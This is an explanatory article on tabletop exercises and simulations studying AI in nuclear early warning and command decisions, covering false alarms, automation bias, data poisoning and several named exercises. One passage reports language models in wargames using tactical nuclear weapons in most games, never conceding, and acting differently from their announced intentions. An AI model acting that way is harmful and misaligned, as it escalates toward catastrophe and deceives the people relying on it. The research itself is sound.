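# Tabletop exercises on AI in nuclear early warning and command decisions

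## Nuclear early warning, launch decisions and tabletop exercises

Nuclear early warning means detecting a possible missile attack, and judging whether it is real, before the weapons land. Satellites, radars and intelligence agencies supply the evidence. In the United States, the president alone decides how to respond. Computers have played a part in this work since the 1950s, and newer forms of artificial intelligence may play a larger one. Research institutes have therefore run tabletop exercises on the subject since about 2018. In these exercises, people play national leaders or their advisers, receive warnings or advice from a fictional AI system, and decide what to do. Most public detail about warning and command concerns the United States; Russia and China publish far less.

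### Who decides, and what serves the decision

Nuclear command and control is the authority to direct nuclear weapons, which in American doctrine belongs to the president. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the facilities, equipment, communication links, procedures and people through which the president exercises that authority. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes the two as the ways and the means. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems.

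A government can keep the launch decision wholly in human hands, as several have pledged to do, while AI in the supporting systems changes what those humans see. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, thinks a machine with launch authority is a well-understood danger and fairly easy to prohibit. The harder case is a leader who does not know that AI has shaped the intelligence they receive, perhaps through a conventional sensor or analysis tool that nobody counts as part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

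### From sensor to order

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows a hypothetical Russian first strike through the American system. The first sign would probably come from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust. Large ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere cover the missiles' polar routes. People cannot read the raw output of either kind of sensor unaided, so software has to pick the missile out of the background, a task called signal processing. Software has done this from the start. The radars of the late 1950s and 1960s already filtered their cluttered returns automatically, and by the 1970s satellite systems could recognise the infrared signature of a missile plume.

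Early-warning software today is largely rule-based, meaning it applies conditions written by people. It identifies a launch, estimates the trajectory and passes the result to human operators to validate, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology. The proposed next step is machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a program of this kind for the US Space Force. The program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile, with the aim of reducing false tracks. Agahi also describes proposals to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and to detect a failing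 sensor from odd patterns in its readings.

Operators then have to work out what the tracks mean. AI can help with data fusion, which merges many sources into one picture. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attack, has a tool named Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, which used to be held in separate systems. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests that AI could also compare the sensor data with records of earlier launches and quickly add intelligence on the readiness of the adversary's forces.

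Mishra and Reiner describe software that would study deployments, force movements and other indicators to warn of a nuclear threat before any launch. A second sensor can confirm a radar track because the track corresponds to an object in the sky, but it cannot confirm a forecast of what a rival government is about to do.

If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, officers bring more senior people onto secure lines in stages. Participants weigh the warning data in a threat assessment conference, confirm the details and coordinate the response in a missile attack conference, and oversee the sending of orders in a final conference. The calls link the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the command centre in the Pentagon and US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. Each call follows a script, and the whole process must fit within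 the missiles' flight time, perhaps 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack.

People propose using AI at this stage as a decision-support system, which is software that assesses, predicts or recommends while a person decides. Decision aids have existed for as long as nuclear weapons. The president's is a binder of reference material called the "Black Book". Long imagines changing it gradually. The same pages might first appear on a tablet, then gain links to other databases. Later versions might infer from the president's searches what he or she was looking for, and then recommend courses of action with their pros and cons. Long finds each step potentially reasonable but thinks each probably adds risk, and leaves open where the aid would begin to change the decision. Hays imagines something closer to a war game running in near real time, which would estimate how the adversary might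 respond to each American move.

The president can launch once the warning appears reliable, wait for the first detonations, or ride out the attack and retaliate afterwards. The United States deliberately keeps its intentions vague. Launch on warning, which means firing after detection and before impact, depends most on the warning system because no detonation has yet confirmed the attack. To give an order, the president proves his or her identity with a code card and chooses among prepared options. Staff turn the choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and send it by several routes at once. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act together to carry it out. AI could also be used in this process. Long rates rerouting damaged communications as low risk, and software that reassigns targets on its own when a missile fails as high risk.

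### Always, never and the two-sensor rule

American officials sum up the purpose of all this as "always/never". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never be usable without that order. Hays gives the technical terms for these requirements as positive control and negative control, respectively.

If early warning misses an attack, the forces or the president may not survive to act, which threatens the "always" rule. A false alarm could lead to a mistaken launch, which the "never" rule does not strictly cover. A president who believed the alarm could give a valid order, and the codes, locks and two-person checks would let it through because they stop only unauthorised use. The main protection against a mistaken but authorised launch is the quality of the warning and the doubt of the people who read it.

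For this reason the American system looks for evidence from independent kinds of sensor, a requirement specialists call dual phenomenology. An infrared satellite detects heat, while a radar detects radio waves that bounce off a solid object, so sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm on the satellite without affecting the radar. Suppose, for illustration, that each kind of sensor raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the causes are unrelated, both will do so on the same day only about once in a million days (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

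The rule takes time to satisfy, because satellites detect the launch first and a radar cannot detect the missile until it rises into view. Hays remarks that the satellite indication alone might be enough to wake the president, who could then be deliberating before any radar had confirmed it.

The arithmetic also fails if the two streams share a cause of error. A fault or an intruder in a computer that handles both could make them agree falsely. This is the main worry about AI data fusion, and specialists weigh it differently. Long expects the added risk of an AI false alarm to be modest compared with the risk in the present semi-automated process, but gives no figures for either. Hays is less certain, and asks how much weight to give data from the newer satellite networks, which lack the strict nuclear certification of the older ones, and how anyone could assure the result if machine learning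 merged the data.

### Two false alarms

In November 1979 NORAD's computers showed signs of a Soviet missile attack because exercise data from a training tape had got into the live warning system. Officers convened a threat assessment conference but, Hays notes, never escalated it to a missile attack conference. No sensor had misread anything, since the false data entered further along in the system. Having two kinds of sensor protects against this sort of error only if someone checks what the sensors themselves are detecting.

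In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. According to Messmer (2025) in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, he thought the Americans were unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and had seen little testing. The system had mistaken unusual sunlight through clouds for missiles. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for breaking protocol.

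Writers on AI often return to Petrov. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is hard to know, because Petrov's task was to report, and superiors would still have had to judge the report. Petrov doubted the warning because of the enemy's likely behaviour and the machine's record, neither of which came from the data on the screen. A successor with a mature and usually accurate AI system would have only the first reason for doubt. Horowitz fears that a state might trust its algorithms enough to remove the watch officers, or that an officer might stay at the post but leave the judgement to the machine.

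### AI in the warning chain today

Sources from 2025 and 2026 disagree on whether NC3 uses AI at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a February 2025 workshop in Washington where thirty specialists, some of them from government, broadly agreed that it does, mainly in early warning and signal processing. They mostly meant "classic", rule-based AI, used for instance to fuse data from several command centres. The United States was probably exploring machine learning as well, but it was unclear whether it was considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. In September 2025, however, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures.

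Part of the conflict is over what counts as AI. Horowitz points out that people tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works, and by that habit the old rule-based filters are simply computing. But definitions don't explain all of the conflict. A background paper for the same workshop says that AI in this context generally means machine learning, yet it also says that the US military has for years used narrow AI tools for signals intelligence and early warning, some of them within NC3. The safest reading is that automation in early warning is old and extensive, that it probably now includes some machine learning, and that there is no public evidence of an AI adviser in the president's conference.

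Official statements about AI in nuclear command have changed faster than confirmed practice. Mishra and Reiner note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review did not mention AI directly. In March 2025 the head of Strategic Command told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop, meaning the system could not act until a person approved. In 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi, who describes those plans, adds that the existing warning systems still depend on human operators to interpret incoming data.

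Other projects are peripheral to the chain. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reports that the US Air Force wants a single AI interface to its land-based nuclear missiles' maintenance data, which is spread across some 60 disconnected systems. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers also see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence. Missile defence is not part of NC3, but both have to watch for the same missiles.

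The workshop participants knew of no agreed US guidance for judging where AI belongs in NC3, and they thought much of the current equipment was too old to run AI. An exercise in which AI helps merge sensor data is therefore close to current practice, but one in which AI advises a president to strike involves a system the exercise's designers had to imagine.

### Why researchers use tabletop exercises

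A tabletop exercise is a facilitated session in which people in assigned roles discuss and decide how to respond to a fictional scenario. As the scenario develops, the organisers introduce new pieces of information, called injects, such as a missile warning or a message from the rival. Players debate what each inject means and choose a response, which may affect what happens next. Observers take notes, and players usually explain their decisions in a discussion afterwards.

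In a survey, researchers give a short written scenario to hundreds or thousands of people, often changing one detail at random, and compare the answers. This can measure the effect of that detail, such as whether a warning came from a person or a machine. But respondents normally answer alone and see no later events that might make them regret their choice. Players in a tabletop exercise argue with each other and face the consequences of their decisions within the scenario, though the results allow much less statistical analysis. A group of ten produces only one decision, and one forceful player may have made it.

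A computer simulation can run the same crisis thousands of times, with programmed rules or, more recently, AI models making the leaders' decisions. Its basic weakness here is that it includes no people. How people treat a machine's warning is the open question, and anyone who uses such a simulation to study it has to assume the answer.

Researchers accept the small numbers because there is very little other evidence. No state has ever fired nuclear weapons on warning of an attack. Horowitz writes that the use of AI in the nuclear field is too new for its effects to be assessed empirically, and Messmer makes a similar point about the scarcity of data from nuclear crises. Developers also have no large record of real nuclear attacks on which to train a warning algorithm, so they would have to use simulated ones, and errors in the simulations could lead to errors in its warnings.

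Shanahan calls exercises, war games and tabletop simulations "crucial, yet insufficient", arguing that no current model can capture the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis. In an exercise, players know that nobody will die, few have held the office they are playing, and the organisers decide in advance whether the missiles in the scenario are real. An exercise can show that a group of informed people is capable of a certain mistake and how they reasoned their way to it, but not how often a real government would make the same mistake.

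### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means following a machine's output despite available evidence that should have led to doubt. Shanahan expects it to be worst in a nuclear crisis, when time is short, signs are ambiguous and stress is extreme. Participants in the 2025 workshop heard that considerable research documents people following a machine's instructions even when they can see obvious reasons not to.

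Algorithm aversion, the opposite error, means giving a machine's output less weight than its record deserves, or less than the same advice from a person. Nuclear specialists recognise this error but write about it less. A background paper for the workshop warned that scepticism can lead people to ignore or underuse valuable analysis. Horowitz expects the two errors to follow one another as a technology matures. At first, people expect more than the system can do and stop checking it. Later, the system improves faster than its reputation, and a "trust gap" opens. The goal is calibration, where confidence in the system matches its real performance.

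Both definitions depend on a standard outside the decision itself, so the errors are hard to identify from behaviour alone. Petrov disbelieved a machine, but he had good reasons and was right, so his decision was not aversion. An officer who disbelieved every alarm on principle would have done the same that night. In an exercise, a group that rejects an AI warning may likewise be reasoning well or may simply dislike machines. To tell which, the organisers need to give players information about the system's past accuracy and independent evidence to compare with the warning. Ideally, they would also give another group the same warning from a human analyst.

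## How an exercise puts an AI warning before its players

Before the players arrive, the organisers of an exercise choose the countries, the players' roles, what the AI's output will look like, how much to reveal about its record, and whether the attack in the story is real. Each choice limits what anyone can later conclude from a group's decision, including whether players who doubted the AI had good reason to or simply disliked machines.

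### The parts of a design

Some organisers use real countries and others invent them. Real countries have a history, so players who see a warning of five Chinese missiles can ask, as Petrov did about the Americans, whether anyone would start a war that way. Players also bring whatever they already think of China. To reduce that influence, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, used a "Green State" and a "Purple State" in the 2023 games on which its *Algorithmic Stability* is based. But an invented country has no history, so a player who doubts a warning about Purple State has little to reason from except the briefing packet.

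The players' role matters because a warning changes as it moves up the chain of command. A watch officer has to judge whether tracks on a screen are real, while a president hears a conclusion, probably from a general on a secure line. Many exercises put players somewhere between the two. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise named BOUNDAR(ies), in which players advise a national leader. Advisers can recommend waiting for better evidence, but someone else has to take responsibility for waiting.

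The simplest method is for a facilitator to announce that the AI system assesses an attack to be under way, leaving the players to imagine the rest. Organisers can add a probability, such as an 85 per cent chance that the launch is real, or a mocked-up dashboard showing each track and the system's confidence in it. A few exercises use working software, such as the early prototype in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026). An announcement mostly tests how people react to the idea of an AI. Working software is closer to real use, but players who first see it that day lack the months of routine in which an operator learns when to trust a system.

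Players also need to know how accurate the system is, which organisers often leave out. Participants in BOUNDAR(ies) complained that they had no comprehensive accuracy statistics. A single accuracy figure can also mislead players. Suppose a briefing calls a system 99 per cent accurate, meaning that it detects 99 of every 100 real attacks and stays silent on 99 of every 100 days without one. Suppose also that, in a grave crisis, the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100. Out of 10,000 days, 100 bring an attack and the system flags 99 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 days without an attack, so a warning is right only half the time. If the daily chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, a warning is right about one time in a hundred.

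A group that hears "99 per cent accurate" and still refuses to act may therefore be weighing the odds correctly, in which case recording the refusal as distrust of AI would be a mistake. To interpret the refusal, the organiser has to tell players both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and ask how likely they thought an attack was before the warning.

The organisers also have to decide whether the missiles exist. If they fix this in advance, they can later say which groups misjudged the warning, although a group can reason well and still be wrong. If they leave it open, they can study only the reasoning. Players will try to guess in either case. People who accept an invitation to an exercise on AI and nuclear risk have good reason to expect a false alarm, which could make them look more sceptical than a real command staff. But League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore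 National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games give players a strong bias toward action that is contrary to reality. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know which effect is stronger.

The adversary can be a second team, a member of staff who improvises, or a script. A script keeps the sessions comparable. In the Purple State games, CSIS scripted the adversary to escalate whatever the players did, and had players choose from set menus so that researchers could count their answers. But players cannot calm a scripted adversary down, so a group that holds back after a doubtful warning sees no benefit in the next round and may conclude that restraint was a mistake.

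Organisers then choose what to record. Votes and menu choices are easy to compare but leave out the reasons. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that the value of a game, particularly one played only once or twice, lies in how and why players decide as well as in what they decide. They therefore call the debrief, the discussion after play, analytically essential. They say a game can reveal, for example, which sources of intelligence players discount. For an AI warning, a useful record would include when a group took up or dropped the warning and what someone had just said.

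### The "On the Radar" exercises of 2019

CSIS and researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, held eight exercise sessions between February and October 2019 for a project named On the Radar. The nearly 150 participants ranged from senior people with long government experience to young scholars and nuclear operators. The venues included Berkeley, Livermore, the National Defense University and the Kings Bay naval base.

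The resulting study, CSIS's *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2020), concerns "strategic situational awareness", the ability to see what is happening around a conflict, detect and respond to threats, and tell real attacks from false alarms. Governments had long assumed that more of this awareness makes a crisis safer. The researchers suspected that new ways of getting it might make a crisis more dangerous by provoking the rival, entangling conventional and nuclear systems, or making the information too complex to interpret.

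The exercise used two scenarios about real countries, both set roughly five years ahead. In "Blind Spot", set in 2024, Chinese and Taiwanese naval vessels nearly collide in the Taiwan Strait. China demands that Taiwan withdraw its ships and extends the zone in which it claims to control air traffic. American warships nearby then report large errors in satellite navigation, and several American satellites stop returning pictures of the region. "Risky Business" begins when a crisis is further along. North Korea has attacked a South Korean island, taken 50 marines hostage and sent troops 20 kilometres into the South. In both scenarios, the players had guidance from the president to protect American interests and allies without setting off a wider war.

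Each session had two American teams. A technology team, representing the people who run intelligence collection, listed sensors and tools that could fill gaps in what the United States knew, including an AI application for analysis. A policy team, representing a committee of senior officials from several departments, debated the list and voted on each item, often attaching conditions. The technologists could answer questions but not vote. The table shows how many times the technologists offered each item and how many times the policy team approved it.

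| Capability | China scenario | North Korea scenario |
|---|---|---|
| AI analysis application | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Small satellites | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Cyber espionage through unknown software flaws | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Drones | 15 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Uncrewed underwater vehicles | 9 of 15 | 1 of 3 |
| Uncrewed surface vessels | 3 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Crewed stealth aircraft | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
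| Small sensors placed on the ground | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Policy teams approved the AI tool on eight of nine occasions, a higher share than for anything else on the list. Yet CSIS also found that the same teams mistrusted unfamiliar technology and assumed it was likely to fail. The best explanation is probably that the software sorts data at home and does not cross a border. Policy teams worried most about entering the rival's territory, waters or airspace, and about how the rival would interpret it. They debated drones at length and approved them only with tight limits on where they could fly.

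They set different conditions for the AI tool. Operators had to have high confidence in it before using it, it had to be tested before the crisis, and allies were to receive its results but not its methods. These demands are sensible, but they were easy to make in the exercise because nobody had to produce the test results or go without the tool if the results were poor.

More importantly for early warning, the policy teams were voting on how to gather and process information. Their votes suggest that experienced people would use an AI analysis tool during a nuclear crisis if someone vouched for it, but they don't show how those people would respond if the tool later reported a missile launch.

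The clearest result was how the two teams viewed each other. Technologists were repeatedly surprised by decisions they thought "irrational" or too cautious, given how well the equipment worked. Policy players were frustrated that the technologists could not explain what a risky sensor would add to a safer one, and kept asking them to do more homework. Policy players also cared much more about what their actions would signal to the rival. Some wanted to fly crewed aircraft because the rival would see them, while the technologists thought drones could collect the same information at less risk. If a real warning system involves the same two groups, the people who understand its error rate may not understand what it would mean to act on an error.

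Real-world news also affected play. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. The next group to play the China scenario spent much of its time on the danger that China would be tempted to attack an uncrewed aircraft, and decided to send crewed aircraft into the disputed area first. CSIS suggests that this may have been recency bias, giving too much weight to the latest event. A well-publicised AI failure in the week before an exercise could plausibly have a similar effect on players' trust in the exercise's fictional system.

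CSIS describes the series as a learning experience for players and observers and did not design it to produce figures that others could replicate, so the counts in the table need caution. The AI tool came up six times in five sessions on China, so the table counts offers of the tool, not groups. Some of the numbers also conflict with the accompanying text, which reports that policy teams in the North Korea scenario never approved crewed aircraft and approved fixed underwater sensor nets three times out of four. These problems do not directly affect the AI tool's figures, but a difference of one or two votes in such a table means very little.

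### Four worlds in one day

The Institute for Security and Technology, which had earlier organised BOUNDAR(ies), used a very different format on 10 April 2025, when it brought more than 60 people together in Washington for a day. According to the institute's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025), they included the Pentagon's director for NC3, the head of the Air Force's NC3 division, a former chief American arms-control official, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir. Mishra and Reiner wrote their primer on AI in nuclear command for this meeting, to give participants a common idea of what "novel" AI meant.

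The organisers wrote four hypothetical worlds for the day, based on two uncertainties: how far states would bring AI into NC3 by about 2030, and what international rules would govern it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* describes all four in full.

In the "AI Stability Zone", states use AI widely but under agreed rules. AI errors have nearly caused disasters in Ukraine and Taiwan, frightening states into cooperating, and almost all nuclear-armed states have signed a declaration started by the United States and China. AI helps to detect threats, but states forbid it to change or even recommend nuclear target lists. In the "AI Arms Race", states use AI just as heavily but without these rules. AI systems revise target lists in real time, and human oversight is mainly a formality.

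In "Human-Controlled Stability", governments confine AI to logistics, maintenance and similar support, although analysts suspect that it has gradually come to filter intelligence too, without anyone fully noticing. In "Asymmetric Instability", the United States and China are cautious with AI, while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea have rushed it into early warning and even target selection, and their systems have already produced false alarms.

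Groups then considered what each world would mean for strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting (changing target lists as the situation develops). They had to name eight to ten events that could lead to their world by 2030, suggest safeguards and identify unintended consequences. On strategic warning, the organisers asked how AI would affect detection and response times, and what risks would come from false positives or from relying too heavily on it. They also asked participants not to "fight the scenario" by disputing whether such a world could exist.

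The Institute for Security and Technology published its main findings that December in *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025). It concluded that a lack of human control, transparency and shared definitions makes miscalculation and unintended escalation more likely as AI enters NC3. It also found that no existing framework credibly covers how to certify and verify AI in military systems, let alone nuclear ones. It called for policy, military and technical people to have access to war games made specifically for AI in NC3, so they could test decision-support tools under stress.

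Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, reported soon after the event that NC3 operators do not want to build in powerful new tools, because they do not trust them and doubt the quality of the data. He nevertheless expected AI to "seep" over time into warning, the merging of intelligence and the planning of options. If he is right on both points, operators may end up with tools they did not want and do not trust.

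The April 2025 format could produce only opinions, because no group received a warning that it had to accept or reject. Participants could say that leaders might rely too heavily on AI, but the exercise could not show whether they would do so themselves with a missile apparently on the way.

The scenario texts also contained many of the risks that the groups were supposed to find. The text for the AI Stability Zone stated that machine learning had reduced false alarms, and it mentioned strategists who feared relying too much on automated cues under pressure. When a participant then listed overreliance as a danger, an observer could not easily tell whether the idea came from experience or from the handout.

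The format still has uses that a crisis game lacks. It let the people who run NC3 question the people who build AI models, and compare three functions across four futures in a single day. That suits a search for gaps in knowledge, and the findings are largely a list of such gaps. The call for purpose-built war games implies that the question of how people would behave remained open.

### What a larger number of sessions could fix

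Exercises of every format share several weaknesses, including the small number of sessions. On the Radar had nearly 150 participants, but they decided in groups over eight sessions. If eight groups faced an identical false warning, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of them fired, even if such groups would fire 31 per cent of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a launch rate above 1 per cent by the same standard, organisers would need about 300 sessions without a launch.

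Organisers invite people who know the subject, who are better stand-ins for real advisers than students would be. But specialists who choose to spend a day discussing the dangers of AI may be warier of it than the staff of a real command centre. Players may also be bolder than they would be in office because their decisions can't kill anyone, or more restrained because respected colleagues are watching.

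In most cases the organisers invent the AI system. If they describe a brittle one, players will probably distrust it, and the result then reflects the description more than it reflects AI. They also usually write the debrief, choose which remarks to quote and draw the policy lessons. The April 2025 findings, for example, appeared in the announcement of a newly funded second phase of the institute's own project, alongside the conclusion that substantial further work was necessary. That conclusion may well be correct, but readers can judge it only from the organisers' summary.

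*Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) proposes experimental wargaming as a remedy. Researchers would reduce a game to a few simple rules, change one thing at a time, such as whether the players have AI decision support, and run dozens or even hundreds more sessions than a traditional game allows. Players would still argue and face consequences over several turns, which Rautenbach thinks makes their behaviour more realistic than answers to a survey. Rautenbach argues that simple rules need not make a game rigid, since chess has strict rules and still leaves a great deal of room for invention. Rautenbach describes a tabletop exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology as valuable but not specifically experimental.

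In an early-warning exercise, organisers could vary the most obvious factor by telling some groups that the warning comes from an AI and others that it comes from a human analyst, with the same stated error rate for both. If groups acted less often on the AI's warning, that would be much stronger evidence that players dislike the machine than a single group's refusal to act. Fixed procedures would also leave organisers less freedom in how they write up the results.

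Repeating a game does not fix its other weaknesses. However many groups play, they all know that nobody will die, and they may all misjudge an imaginary machine in the same way. Repetition is also expensive. League and Dawson say that players' backgrounds, their physical and mental state on the day, the staff who judge the moves and the structure of the game can each affect the outcome. They conclude that even a well-funded programme with human players could not run enough games to account for all these factors. Senior officials are especially scarce, so the more often researchers repeat a game, the less its players are likely to resemble a president's advisers. Researchers therefore need both small expert exercises, to suggest which errors are plausible, and large experiments, to estimate how often those errors occur among the people available.

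### AI models in the leaders' chairs

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can play hundreds of games in hours, which makes them a tempting substitute for human players. In the best-known recent attempt, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

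These games cannot show how people treat a machine's warning, because they have no human players and no early-warning system that reports to the leaders. The nearest equivalent is a feature that occasionally replaced a chosen move with a more aggressive one. Only the side whose move was replaced knew it was an accident. The opponent therefore faced a real attack that it could mistake for a deliberate one, whereas a false alarm reports an attack that has not happened.

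The models also cannot simply stand in for people. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says such simulations are useful only after they are calibrated against known patterns of human reasoning. The models put the critical threshold at all-out nuclear war, while human leaders have avoided any nuclear use since 1945. Payne also cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same US–China crisis.

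League and Dawson found that the rules of the game may matter as much as the player. In their small trial, AI leaders in a border dispute kept finding ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. They could not say which difference explained the result, because they ran each version only a few times and allowed free-form moves instead of using Payne's fixed menu. More runs of one model would not help much, because every copy has the same biases.

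Panda and Reddie would rather use the models to support human players, for instance by drafting injects, preparing answers to players' likely questions, and sorting through hundreds of pages of debrief notes. That could make repeated games with people cheaper. League and Dawson agree, but they also want AI inside the games, because they expect future decisions to come from teams of people and machines. Researchers would need both in the game to study how such a team responds to a warning.

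## Players who discount machine warnings

The main public evidence that experienced people may discount an AI system's output in a nuclear crisis comes from BOUNDAR(ies), the exercise whose players complained that they had no comprehensive accuracy figures. It was part of a year-long project for the US State Department's arms control bureau, for which Wehsener and colleagues also held roundtables and workshops. The project's participants included senior staff from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office, and AI researchers from industry, especially AI safety specialists.

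### The rounds and the main finding

Players acted as national security advisers to an executive during a crisis among four fictional countries. The organisers planned four main rounds and two half-rounds, giving AI a larger role in nuclear command as play went on. Round 1 covered the first integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications, and in round 1.5 an adversary tried to match and outdo that integration. In round 2, data fusion combined the AI-enabled sources into one stream. That stream fed a decision-support algorithm in round 3, and the algorithm came under attack in round 3.5. Round 4 added targeting to the decision-support system. The scenarios also differed in how far the conflict had escalated.

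Players had to decide whether to develop and deploy such systems, and how to respond once the systems were in use. The order of the rounds may have affected their answers. A group that had just dealt with an attack on its decision aid had a new reason to doubt the targeting tools that came next, whatever it thought of targeting software in general.

Players discounted information from AI decision-support tools and expressed more confidence in human sources. Wehsener and colleagues call this perhaps their most pronounced result, but they did not measure the size of the gap and recommend studying it further. They do not report how many players took part or how many held each view. They write that an appendix provides the full design documents, but it contains scales of confidence-building measures, which are steps states can take to reassure each other. Another team could not use this material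 to repeat the exercise or check how the organisers worded the AI's output.

The finding also does not establish algorithm aversion, because the players had no record of the system's accuracy and the published account does not describe a comparable warning from a person.

Discounting a machine can be a serious mistake. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly overrode it with their own judgement. But in nuclear early warning, a president who doubts a true warning loses time and perhaps some of the country's forces, but may still be able to retaliate, while one who believes a false warning may start a nuclear war. Some extra doubt may therefore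 be sensible even about an accurate system, at least for a country whose forces can survive a first strike.

### Why the players doubted the systems

Many of the players' doubts were about missing information. They reasonably wanted to know how the military had tested each system, what data went into it, how they could tell normal from abnormal behaviour, and how well it would work in unfamiliar conditions. The organisers could have answered these questions by adding fictional test results to the briefing packet, which might have reduced the distrust.

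A briefing would help less with the players' lack of practice. Some players pointed out that decision makers already learn how far to doubt human intelligence. An official may discover over several years, for example, that one agency tends to exaggerate and another reports late. Nobody in the exercise had comparable experience with an algorithm's mistakes, and reading its error rate doesn't provide that experience. This is a reason to expect officials' distrust to fade if they see the system succeed and fail many times, but early warning rarely provides enough cases.

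Players also said that people, unlike machines, can explain how they reached a judgement. Several objected that officials may overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence. This is a good objection, because an analyst can fluently explain a wrong conclusion, and the exercise supplied no error rate for human sources either. But even an analyst who is no more accurate than the machine has an advantage over a bare output on a screen, because an official can ask the analyst what evidence would change their mind or who in the office disagreed.

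The players' other major fear was data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data an AI system learns from or takes in. An attacker might add false examples during training so that the system overlooks a certain kind of launch, or feed false tracks into the live data. Players often asked how they could be certain this had not already happened. They worried most when they had to rely on a single system that merged many sources, since merging can remove the separate readings they might otherwise have compared.

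Some players suggested going back to the last dataset they trusted, and others asked whether that was technically feasible. Operators would need to know when the corruption began, and they would lose any newer data about the crisis.

Unlike the other causes of doubt, data poisoning remains a concern even when a system has a good test record, because last year's results cannot show that today's data are clean. Wehsener and colleagues warn that attackers could benefit from the uncertainty itself, which might paralyse leaders or lead them to escalate by mistake. If so, an attacker might gain something merely by persuading leaders that their data could be corrupt. Those leaders might then misjudge when to trust the system.

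### What engineers and officials meant by "explainability"

The AI researchers and the policy specialists distrusted the fictional systems for different reasons. The researchers asked whether such systems could realistically exist. The policy specialists could not judge that, but they tended to distrust whatever was hard to understand.

AI researchers and policy specialists both wanted explainable systems, but they meant different things by the term. To AI researchers, explainability is a set of methods, built into a model or applied afterwards, that help people see how it produced a result. Such a method might rank sensor readings by their influence on a warning. Policy specialists often meant that an expert could describe to them how the system had reached its conclusion.

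A president's adviser might ask whether a warning system is explainable, and an engineer might answer yes because the software can show which readings mattered most. The adviser could take this to mean that someone can say why the object is a missile and not a satellite launch. Both would have spoken honestly, but the adviser would now trust the warning because of a misunderstanding. Wehsener and colleagues expect these two meanings to conflict in a nuclear crisis if decision makers rely heavily on AI, and say that existing technical methods are limited.

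Better explanations may reduce distrust. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of a study of military decision-making that found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a decision could cause high collateral damage. If aversion grows with the stakes, it could be even stronger in a nuclear crisis, though the summary does not mention nuclear decisions. In the study, adding explainable-AI features reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But Kahn and colleagues write that overly simple or demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who know little about AI.

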